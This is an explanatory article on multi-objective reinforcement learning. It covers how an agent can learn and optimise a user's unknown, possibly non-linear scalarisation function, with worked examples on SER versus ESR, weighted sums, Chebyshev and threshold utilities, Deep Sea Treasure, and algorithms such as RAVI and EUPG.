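# Learning a user's unknown scalarisation function in multi-objective reinforcement learning

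## What is a scalarisation function, and why would an agent not know it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is ordinarily a single number, but many tasks have conflicting aims, and multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each. A scalarisation function is a rule that combines these numbers into one, so that the agent can compare different mixes of results and choose the best. The right function depends on the user, since two people may want the same car driven differently on the same road. Few users could write their function down, so the agent has to infer it from what they can tell it, such as which of two outcomes they prefer.

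*Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car on a daily commute. Beyond some point, the car can only go faster by driving less smoothly. Its passenger might want the ride to be comfortable enough before the car goes any faster, but drop that condition for a day after hearing of an emergency.

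### The model

The standard description of such a task is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, give it six parts. For the car they would be roughly these:

- S, the states: where the car is, how fast it is going, what the traffic around it is doing.
- A, the actions: accelerate, brake, change lane.
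- T, the transition function: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- γ, the discount factor: a number from 0 up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- μ, the probability of starting in each state.
- r, the reward function: after every step it returns a vector with one number per objective, say −1 for each second on the road and a penalty for each jolt.

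Only the last part differs from the single-objective model. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish, here one trip, is an episode, and the discounted sum of its reward vectors is the return vector:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Traffic varies, so the same policy produces a different R on different days. The average, E[R], is the usual summary of what a policy achieves.

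Suppose three policies have average scores of (8, 3), (5, 6) and (4, 5) for speed and comfort, on invented scales of 0 to 10. One policy Pareto-dominates another when its average is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one, so (5, 6) dominates (4, 5). The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, here (8, 3) and (5, 6). Nothing in the model ranks these two against each other.

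A scalarisation function u maps a vector with d entries to one number, u: ℝᵈ → ℝ, and many papers call it the utility function. Researchers usually assume at least that u is monotone, meaning that if v is at least as good as v′ in every objective, then u(v) ≥ u(v′). Hayes and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an "objective" means something the user always wants more of. Both they and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) state a stricter version, in which any gain must raise u. Read strictly, that excludes a passenger who wants a comfort score of 4 and doesn't care about going higher, so the weaker form, which Deschamps and colleagues use, suits thresholds better. Without some assumption of this kind, u could be any function, and an algorithm could not discard any policy because each might be some user's favourite.

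A weighted sum such as 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort is monotone, but so are many functions that no choice of weights can reproduce, such as one that requires a minimum level of comfort. The number of policies the agent has to prepare therefore depends on what it can assume about u. It needs a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every u the user might have. If u is a weighted sum, a convex coverage set is enough, and it can be much smaller than the Pareto front. If the agent can assume only that u is monotone, and cannot mix policies at random, it generally needs a policy for every point on the front.

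### Good on average, or good every time

There are two ways to apply u to a policy whose results vary. Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages first and applies u to the average. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies u to each episode and then averages:

SER: u(E[R])

ESR: E[u(R)]

Deschamps and colleagues imagine a passenger who wants a minimum of both speed and comfort, and a car that maximises speed for the first half of the year and comfort for the second. Suppose the passenger needs at least 4 on each scale, so u is 1 when both minimums are met and 0 otherwise, and the car scores (9, 1) for speed and comfort on fast days and (1, 9) on smooth days. The year averages (5, 5), so the car scores 1 under SER. It scores 0 under ESR, because the passenger was dissatisfied every day. A car that scores (4, 4) every day gets 1 under both criteria.

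The right criterion depends on whether good episodes can make up for bad ones. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time with one who cannot be late on any day. SER fits the first commuter and ESR the second. ESR is also the natural choice for a patient who will go through a treatment only once, because there are no later episodes to average over. For a weighted sum, the two criteria give the same result, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

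With other functions, the two criteria can favour different options. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user with u(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² and two options. Option 1 yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. Option 2 yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1.

| | Average return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
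| Option 1 | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Option 2 | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The same user with the same u should take option 1 under SER and option 2 under ESR. Option 1 has the higher average in both objectives, so an agent that kept only the Pareto front of averages would discard the option this user prefers under ESR. The paper therefore proposes comparing whole probability distributions of return vectors when single outcomes count and u is unknown. The criterion also affects how an agent should question its user, because a preference between two yearly averages gives different information from a preference between two trips.

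### Why the user cannot simply hand u over

Sometimes u is unknown only temporarily. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must trade commuters' delays against pollution, where the operator buys pollution credits on an open market. Once the day's price is known, the trade-off is easy to calculate, but planning the system takes too long to repeat every day. The problem is harder when nobody can ever put the preference into numbers. For example, a new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and nobody can say how many minutes of delay the view is worth. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same point about a seriously ill patient, who would find it very difficult to state an exact function covering every hypothetical trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects.

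Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is a standing objection to all this. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals, so a designer should simply find the right number. Roijers and colleagues grant that one can often find a number in principle, such as valuing the lost view by the fall in nearby house prices. But they argue that this makes people express their preferences in an unnatural way. Weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, which is why decision analysts normally show clients the alternatives before asking what they prefer. The dispute is therefore more about who can find u, and how, than about whether it exists. Roijers and colleagues assume that it does, if only somewhere in the user's thinking. That is a substantial assumption when the "user" is a committee whose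 members disagree, or a passenger whose wishes change with the day's news.

In practice an engineer often guesses the scalarisation function. The engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this procedure examines only the reward functions someone happened to try, and that the effect of a change is hard to foresee. For example, doubling the reward for electricity in a power system may not double the electricity produced. They cite research on wet clutches, where a controller must engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. An early study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several scalarisation functions and found some better policies, which someone who saw only the first result would have had no reason to look for.

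They also object that software engineers lack the authority to set these numbers. Whoever sets them for a reservoir decides how much flood risk a unit of irrigation is worth, and that decision belongs to a government.

### Three things an agent may have to learn

An agent may not know its environment, its reward vector or u, and each case calls for different methods. An agent that does not know its environment does not know T, for instance how often a certain junction jams. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by trial and error.

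An unknown reward vector is easy to confuse with an unknown u, because researchers address both by asking people for preferences. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a system that infers the reward functions themselves from the conflicting preferences of several teachers, while learning policies that balance them. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds a model of several rewards from preference data. Suppose a passenger prefers yesterday's trip to today's. If the car has no measure of comfort, this preference helps it learn what makes a ride comfortable. Now suppose the car has a clock and a motion sensor, and recorded 30 minutes with two hard jolts yesterday and 25 minutes with six today. From the same preference, it learns that this passenger would accept five more minutes to avoid four jolts, which is a fact about u. Learning a scalarisation function is the second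 problem, in which the agent observes the reward vectors but doesn't know the rule for trading one entry against another.

### Asking afterwards, or along the way

The traditional approach to an unknown u involves the user only after learning. In the learning phase, the agent computes a coverage set. In the selection phase, somebody picks one policy from it, either by calculation, if u has become explicit by then (for example, because the price of the credits is now known), or by looking through the alternatives. In the execution phase, the agent carries out the chosen policy. A major advantage of this approach is that the user can easily change their mind. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the system can switch to another policy at once, whereas a single-objective agent would have to train again.

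The drawback of this set is its size. If the agent assumes only that the scalarisation function is monotonic, finding the set can require too much computation, and much of that effort goes into policies this user would never want. A long list of vectors is also little help to someone who has to choose from it, and Hayes and colleagues, in their practical guide, treat how to present large, high-dimensional sets to users as an open question.

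The guide also describes interactive decision support, in which the agent asks the user about their preferences while it learns. In its example of a journey planner, the user finds it easier to express preferences about cost and travel time than about comfort and reliability, so the planner occasionally shows a few candidate journeys for the user to rank. The agent only has to end up with one policy instead of a whole set, and it can stop working on parts of the front that the user's answers suggest they are unlikely to prefer. But it has to ask some questions before it knows well what the environment allows, and each question takes up the user's time.

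Vamplew and colleagues describe an intermediate design by Harland and co-workers, in which the agent first learns a Pareto set, then follows one policy and watches the user's reaction after every action. If the user shows displeasure, the agent apologises, revises its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits the revised model.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Many experiments in this field use the same small simulated task, in which a submarine looks for treasure on the sea floor. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. The submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells, of which it can reach 60, and moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Every step adds −1 to the time objective. The treasure objective stays at 0 until the submarine reaches a treasure, which adds the treasure's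 value and ends the episode. Treasures further away are worth more. Bumping into the sea floor or wandering until the 1,000-step limit only wastes time, so the Pareto front consists of the shortest route to each treasure. A scalarisation function here might express a deadline by giving higher scores to more valuable treasures collected within ten steps and zero to any collected later.

The task is small enough to solve with a table of 240 entries, one for each pair of cell and move. Researchers can work out the exact front, which makes it easy to score a method. However, different papers put different values on the treasures. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports a concave front of ten points, whereas *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026), which still calls the task a standard benchmark, describes the front as strictly convex. On the original map, a weighted sum can pick out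 only two of the ten policies, according to *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so its experiments use a redrawn map on which every treasure is best for some weights. The version documented on MO-Gymnasium's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page loads a convex map by default, with a top treasure of 23.7, and the user has to request the concave one. Success on a convex map is weak evidence that a method can handle a u that is not a weighted sum.

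The task is also deterministic. A submarine that follows a fixed route gets the same return vector every time, so u(E[R]) equals E[u(R)], and a method designed for the wrong criterion can still score perfectly.

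## Why are weights on the objectives not enough?

A weighted sum can only choose an option that comes out best for some set of weights, and a user's favourite option may not come out best for any. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, give a small example. The agent faces a multi-armed bandit, which is a problem without states: it picks one of several options, observes a random result and picks again. There are two objectives and five options, with average results of (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The user's scalarisation function is

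u(x, y) = 6.25xy

with negative results counted as zero. This user likes (0.4, 0.4) best, because 6.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1. The two extremes, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), are worth 0.5625 each, and the remaining two options are worth nothing.

Now suppose the agent uses a weight of w for the first objective and 1 − w for the second:

- (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4, whatever w is.
- (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 − 0.8w.
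- (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.1 + 0.8w.

The scores of the two extremes always add up to 1, so the better of them is at least 0.5, and no choice of w makes (0.4, 0.4) win. On a graph, that point lies in a dent in the Pareto front, below the straight line between the extremes.

Asking the user doesn't help if the agent treats the answers as evidence about weights. Let w be the weight on the first objective. If the user prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), then 0.4 > 0.9 − 0.8w, so w must be above 0.625. If they also prefer it to (0.9, 0.1), w must be below 0.375. No weight fits both answers, so the agent has to treat one of them as a mistake even though both are truthful. Roijers and colleagues ran an algorithm of this kind, interactive Thompson sampling, on the five options. Its user regret, the value lost by not taking the best option from the start, never began to level off, whereas it did for their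 own algorithm, GUTS, which doesn't assume weights.

In their 2014 survey, Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner might choose the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals, even if no weights on the two minerals would favour it.

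### Mixing the extremes

One reply is that the agent can switch between options. If it takes each extreme half the time, its average result is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) in both objectives. Under SER, where u applies to the average, this is worth 6.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5625. Weights can find both extremes, so they seem to be enough.

The survey gives a general version of this argument. Suppose the agent picks a policy at random at the start of each episode. Its average return vector is then a weighted average of the policies' average return vectors, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also derives. By mixing neighbouring policies from a convex coverage set, the agent can reach every point on the surface that joins them. No policy can lie above that surface, because it would then beat every policy in the set for some choice of weights, and the set already contains an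 optimal policy for each choice. So under SER, a set computed for weighted sums is enough for any monotone u.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies finite problems in which only long-run averages matter. It shows that with K objectives, for any strictly increasing scalarisation function, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies.

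The agent doesn't need to randomise if later rewards count for enough. In an example from the survey, three actions yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. When the discount factor γ is above 0.5, an agent that alternates between the first two actions gets a higher return in both objectives than one that always takes the third.

However, this argument depends on SER. Under ESR, if every pull returns exactly its average, a pull of either extreme is worth 0.5625, and so is any mixture of the two. The original experiment adds noise with a variance of 0.005 in each objective, which raises the figure only to about 0.58. In general, the ESR value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so it can never exceed the value of the best part. The user in the example would do better with (0.4, 0.4) on every pull. There may also be ethical reasons not to mix, since the survey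 notes that it may be inappropriate to flip a coin to decide a patient's treatment.

Even when mixing is acceptable, weights can't determine the proportions. If the agent takes (0.9, 0.1) a fraction p of the time and (0.1, 0.9) otherwise, its average is (0.1 + 0.8p, 0.9 − 0.8p). The user with u = 6.25xy wants p = 0.5. Another user might need at least 0.7 on the first objective and then want as much as possible of the second, which requires p = 0.75 and gives an average of (0.7, 0.3). Maximising a weighted sum gives p = 1 if the first objective's weight w is above 0.5 and p = 0 if it is below. At exactly 0.5, every mixture scores the same. So weights are enough to find the policies that go into the mixture, but the agent still needs u to choose among the mixtures.

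### Functions that are not weighted sums

Four families of non-linear function are common. The table applies one member of each to the balanced option, the two extremes, and an invented sixth option, (0.3, 0.7). Higher values are better in every row.

| Function | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
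| Chebyshev, equal weights, reference point (1, 1) | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Threshold: x if y is at least 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Generalised Gini, with ⅔ on the lower score | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

A user's utility can be the **product** of the objectives: u(v) = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_d. Economists call this Nash welfare when each factor is one person's wellbeing, and often take the d-th root, which doesn't change the ranking. It suits a user who values a 10% gain equally in every objective and for whom a zero in any objective ruins the result. The scores can't be negative, because two negative scores would multiply into a positive one. In Deep Sea Treasure, where every step gives a time reward of −1, a designer would have to add a constant to the time scores to avoid negative values, and the size of that constant would affect which treasure is best.

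**Chebyshev distance.** The function is u(v) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ − vᵢ|, where z is a reference point at least as good as anything the agent can achieve. It suits a user who wants to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from z. The version in the survey also subtracts a tiny multiple of the total shortfall, so that improvements in the other objectives still count.

A simple utility function with a threshold is u(v) = v₁ if v₂ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise, where v₁ is never negative. A car passenger who wants a minimum level of comfort before any extra speed has this kind of preference.

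**Generalised Gini functions.** The agent sorts the scores from lowest to highest, v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍d₎, and computes

u(v) = α₁v₍₁₎ + α₂v₍₂₎ + … + α_d v₍d₎, with α₁ > α₂ > … > α_d

This function differs from an ordinary weighted sum because the largest weight always goes to whichever objective is doing worst. It therefore favours balance, and only makes sense if the objectives share a common scale. If all the weight goes to the lowest score, the function becomes min(v). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the minimum when it is unclear which of several models of the agent's environment is correct. Each "objective" is the reward under one model, and the agent plans for the worst case.

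All four functions rank (0.4, 0.4) highest among the original five options. But the product and the Gini function rank (0.3, 0.7) above (0.4, 0.4), while the Chebyshev and threshold functions rank it lower. Knowing that a user's preferences are not a weighted sum is therefore not enough for the agent to determine them, and a designer who chooses one of these formulas in advance is still guessing.

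Most of the formulas also contain numbers that somebody has to supply. With a reference point of (1, 1), the Chebyshev function picks (0.4, 0.4) only if the weight on the first objective is between 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights and a reference point of (2, 1), it picks (0.9, 0.1) instead. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) models the user with a Chebyshev function and learns its weights by asking the user to choose between options. The justification is that every point on the Pareto front is the best one for some choice of weights. The model can therefore represent the user's favourite point, but the same weights may not correctly predict how the user ranks the other points.

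### Chebyshev scalarisation in practice

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Chebyshev function to reinforcement learning to find policies that weighted sums miss. Their algorithm, MO Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. In each state, it combines these estimates into one score per action and usually takes the action with the best score. The algorithm itself sets the reference point to the best value found so far in each objective, plus a small constant, so the function changes as the agent learns. The function is therefore used to search the Pareto front and doesn't model any particular user.

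On Deep Sea Treasure, the Chebyshev scalarisation function achieved an average hypervolume of 938, compared with 762 for the linear function. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a set of solutions and a fixed poor result. The Chebyshev function also did better on a three-objective task in which an underpowered car has to escape from a valley.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, got less encouraging results. They trained MO Q-learning on the concave map of Deep Sea Treasure with 11 different settings of the weights, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which keeps sets of undominated return vectors and so needs no weights:

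| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear version found only the nearest and the furthest treasure. The Chebyshev version found those two and one more, which varied between runs. Hypervolume shows little of this difference. The linear version reaches 97% of the maximum with two solutions, because the two extremes account for most of the region that hypervolume measures. A user who wanted a treasure in the middle would get nothing close to it from the linear version.

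The result was reversed in Four-Room, a larger task in which an agent collects three kinds of shape on its way to a goal. Shah and Jeewa tried 64 settings of the weights, and the linear version had a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more solutions, 14 against 11 in the paper's text or 12 against 9 in its table. The true front is unknown, and the task has too many states for Pareto Q-learning, so there is no way to tell how much either version missed.

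In principle, the Chebyshev function can make any point on the front the best one, so these experiments do not show that the function itself is at fault. MO Q-learning applies it separately in every state, and Shah and Jeewa note that this does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy. Both versions also found solutions during training and later lost them. The agent therefore needs both a suitable function and an algorithm that can optimise it.

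### The case for weights

Weights avoid that difficulty. The weighted sum of a return vector equals the sum of the weighted rewards:

w · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …

With a linear scalarisation function, the value of the total reward is the sum of the values of the rewards at each step, so an agent can replace each reward vector r with the single number w · r and use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Luo and Pappas point out that a non-linear function breaks this additivity, which the standard planning equations rely on. This helps explain why, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, linear functions are by far the most popular choice for multi-objective problems.

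Rădulescu and colleagues note that a weighted sum is also correct when every objective is a resource with a market price, like the pollution credits. The weights are then the prices.

Weights are also quick to learn, because with d objectives there are only d − 1 unknown numbers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, provide a guarantee. Their algorithm shows the user two outcomes, x and y, and asks which is better. If the user prefers x, then w · (x − y) > 0, which rules out part of the space of possible weights. After a fixed number of questions chosen to shrink this space quickly, the algorithm switches to a slower procedure that discards candidates until it is within a chosen error ε of the true weights. If the user answers without mistakes, the expected number of questions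 in this second phase is at most of the order of

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

No method can do better than the order of d log(1/ε).

The same paper proves that when two users' utility functions are only known to be monotone, finding the outcome that maximises their total utility can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. This is a good reason not to try to learn arbitrary monotone functions with 20 objectives. But the proof concerns the worst case, and it assumes that the optimum must be exact and that each user values every outcome at either 0 or 1. Approximate learning of smoother functions may still be feasible, especially with only two or three objectives.

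Zilberstein and colleagues then tested their method on the allocation of donor hearts in the United States, using six objectives that included life years gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. The 26 people who completed the study needed about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten more questions, and their learned weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% without the pairs they had called "too close to call". The 80% rises to 94% if wrong predictions are not counted as errors for pairs that the model scores within 0.1 of each other.

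The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, to test whether a predictor that could be non-linear would do better than the weights. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, the best language model predicted 79% of the answers, and the weights predicted 82%.

This is good evidence that weights can be a useful summary of what people want, but there are two reasons for caution. Some of the wrong predictions may come from careless answers and some from preferences that no weights can express, and the study doesn't separate them. The choice of outcomes also makes a weighted sum hard to refute. The algorithm asks about imaginary outcomes whose scores, when squared, add up to 1. With two objectives, x² + y² = 1, and therefore

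(x + y)² = 1 + 2xy

On this curve, a user who cares about the product xy ranks every pair of outcomes exactly as a user with equal weights does, so questions about these outcomes can't distinguish the two users. But they would disagree about which of (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9) is better. With six objectives the match is not exact, but questions about outcomes on a surface that bulges outwards are still a weak test of preferences that matter where the real front has a dent.

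### Recent methods that learn from preferences

Methods that learn the reward vector itself from people's comparisons still tend to combine the objectives linearly. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Pb-MORL), a teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector w, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The method fits a reward vector r̂ so that the stretch with the higher total of w · r̂ is more likely to be preferred. Because the teacher is given the weights, the method can learn the rewards from the answers but not which weights this person would choose. In the main experiments, a program acts as the teacher and answers using a weighted sum, so the tests couldn't have exposed a non-linear preference.

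The paper also proves that the agent can recover the whole of a non-convex Pareto front if the teacher compares policies on one objective at a time, because these comparisons show which policies dominate others. This gives the user the right list of options, but it doesn't show which one they would pick.

*LEMUR* learns a separate reward model for each of its conflicting teachers and assumes that each teacher has a weighted sum in mind. It then trains six policies, each with different weights on the teachers, and leaves the final choice to the people involved. None of these weights come from feedback. In one additional experiment, the researchers replaced the weighted sum over teachers with a generalised Gini function that favours the worst-off teacher, and performance was comparable. An agent can therefore combine learned rewards non-linearly, but the researchers chose this function themselves.

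In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for reducing multi-objective feedback to single-objective feedback, either by fixing the weights in the question or by asking about each objective separately. They let a person say that two outcomes are incomparable, as well as that one is better or that they are equally good. They treat an answer of "incomparable" as a sign that the objectives conflict, and use it to learn a vector of rewards. But their model predicts a clear preference only when one outcome is better in every objective, so it leaves out trade-offs such as preferring (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9).

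## How does an agent act on a non-linear function once it has one?

Even if a user could specify u completely, the agent would still have to optimise it. This is hard when u is not a weighted sum, because the utility of a total return is then generally not the sum of the utilities of its parts.

### Why the usual equation breaks

Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most reward the agent can expect from there on:

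V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

The agent receives r for its next action and lands in state s′. It can solve this equation by working backwards from the end of the episode. It needs only one best action per state, because the reward already collected adds the same amount to every option. A driver who wants to get home fast should take the same route whether the trip so far took five minutes or fifty.

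With a non-linear u, the best option can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a user whose utility is the product of two objectives. From some state, one policy will earn (1, 1) and another (10, 0). On their own, these are worth 1 and 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), which are worth 11 and 100.

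Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a problem with only two steps. The first step pays (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a second payment of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). Their u is the lower of the two totals. With u = xy instead, the policies compare as follows:

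| How the agent chooses the second payment | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|
| Fills whichever objective is still at 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Tosses a coin | 8 | 16 |
| Always takes (4, 0) | 8 | 12 |

An agent that remembers the first payment always ends with (4, 4). An agent that ignores it ends with (4, 4) half the time and with (8, 0) or (0, 8) otherwise, so it scores 8 under ESR whatever odds it uses to choose. Under SER, an agent that chooses by coin toss does as well as one that remembers, because both average (4, 4).

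Applying u to each reward separately and adding up the results would not help in the two-step problem, because every reward there contains a zero, so every policy would score 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls this criterion "returns of scalarised rewards". It is appropriate when the combination of objectives at a single moment matters in itself, for example when a designer wants to penalise dangerous combinations however briefly they last.

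### Adding the past to the state

Under ESR, the remedy comes from splitting the return in two. Let P be the accrued reward, meaning the discounted sum of the reward vectors so far, and let F be the return from step t onwards, discounted as if the episode started there. Then

u(R) = u(P + γᵗF)

The past affects this expression only through P and t, so an agent that tracks both alongside the current state s can forget which states it passed through and the order in which it earned its rewards. Researchers call the combination of s, P and t an augmented state. In the two-step problem, it distinguishes "second step, holding (4, 0)" from "second step, holding (0, 4)", which have different best actions.

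*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Environments with a Distributional Critic* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues) proves that accrued reward is enough when episodes have a fixed maximum length. The proof converts the task into a single-objective one in which the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step and u(P) at the end. Every policy has the same value in both versions, so any single-objective algorithm can be used. (For some functions no best policy exists, as a later section discusses.) However, the conversion gives the agent many more states to learn about and no feedback until the episode ends.

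Researchers often left t out of the augmented state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can reach the same state with the same P after different numbers of steps. Future rewards count for less after more steps, so the best action may differ. They suggest storing γᵗ instead of t, because γᵗ stays between 0 and 1.

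The agent can do without P in some environments. Vamplew and Foale mention those where rewards come only at the end and those that are fully deterministic, because P is then the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. But the second exception fails if the agent needs to act differently on two visits to the same state. Peng and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which a robot taxi has three time steps left and can serve a ride in neighbourhood A, serve a ride in neighbourhood B or drive between them. To serve one ride in each, the taxi has to serve A the first time it is there and leave the second time, so it needs to know either the time or what it has already earned.

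### What exact planning costs

Peng and colleagues rewrite the Bellman equation for augmented states. Let T be the length of the episode and k the number of steps left:

V(s, P, k) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, P + γᵀ⁻ᵏ r(s, a), k − 1)

V(s, P, 0) = u(P)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function u appears only in the second line, which applies when the episode is over and P is the complete return. In the two-step problem, an agent holding (4, 0) with one step left can reach u(8, 0) = 0 or u(4, 4) = 16, so its position is worth 16. Holding (0, 4) with one step left is also worth 16, so the start is too.

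The difficulty is that P can take an enormous number of values. The paper's algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each entry of P down to a multiple of a small number α and fills in a table for every combination of state, rounded P and steps left. For any permitted error ε, the paper proves that a fine enough α gives a policy within ε of the best possible one. The running time is at most of the order of

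|S|² |A| (dT² / δ)ᵈ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, d is the number of objectives, and δ is how close two totals must be to guarantee that their utilities differ by less than ε. A search through all possible histories would take time that grows at least as fast as |S|ᵀ. RAVI removes that dependence, so it can cope with many states, but the number of objectives is still in the exponent.

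The guarantee takes a lot of computation even with two objectives. For u(x, y) = ln(x + 1) + ln(y + 1), episodes of 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula gives α = 0.00025, which means 160 billion possible values of P for each state. The experiments used α = 1, which gives only about 10,000 values.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a grid that coarse, but RAVI still did well in most tests. In one, a taxi had to balance trips between several queues of passengers, and u was the d-th root of the product of the queues' trip counts. With two queues, RAVI scored 7.6 and the best alternative 6.4. With five queues, the scores were 2.3 and 1.2. A method that used equal weights scored 0 in both cases. But when u was the minimum over two queues, RAVI scored 3.0, while simply alternating between single-queue policies scored 4.1.

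The theory also assumes that u is smooth, so it excludes a passenger whose utility drops to zero the moment comfort falls below 4. It allows the next state to be random but requires a fixed reward for each state and action. The environments in the experiments had no randomness.

### Learning from whole episodes

A second approach avoids the Bellman equation. Policy gradient methods represent the policy as a neural network, try it out, and adjust the network to make successful actions more likely. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, adapted this idea to ESR in an algorithm called Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG):

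1. The agent runs one episode. At each step, the network receives the state, the time and the accrued reward, and gives a probability for each action.
2. At the end, the agent applies u to the complete return vector.
3. It changes the network to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the resulting utility.
4. It discards the episode and runs a new one with the updated policy.

In symbols, the agent takes a step that reduces the loss

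L = −Σₜ u(Rₜ⁻ + Rₜ⁺) log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ⁻, t)

where Rₜ⁻ is the reward accrued before step t and Rₜ⁺ is the reward from then on. An ordinary policy gradient would use only the second part.

The paper's example is a cook who has to gather fish and wood before a feast. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, each attempt to gather wood succeeds with probability 0.9, and the walk from the river to the woods takes one time step. Grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so u is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of wood pieces, rounded down. If the cook is at the river with five steps left and has already caught two fish, the cook should leave at once and try to gather four pieces of wood, but a cook with no fish should keep fishing for another step or two.

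Roijers and colleagues tested whether the policy needs the accrued reward as an input and whether u needs to include past rewards, by removing each separately. In the gathering task, policies without the accrued reward as an input did much worse. A version that had this input but applied u only to future rewards learned slightly faster at first, then levelled off, and the full algorithm slowly overtook it. In a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, including past rewards inside u was essential, but giving them to the policy made little difference to the final score and slowed learning a little.

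EUPG works with any u the agent can compute, including one with a sharp threshold, and it doesn't need a grid. But it needs a lot of experience. The sum Rₜ⁻ + Rₜ⁺ is the same at every step of an episode, so a good decision in a bad episode gets the same low credit as the mistakes around it. The agent also has to collect new episodes after every update, because the old ones came from a different policy.

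### When averages mislead

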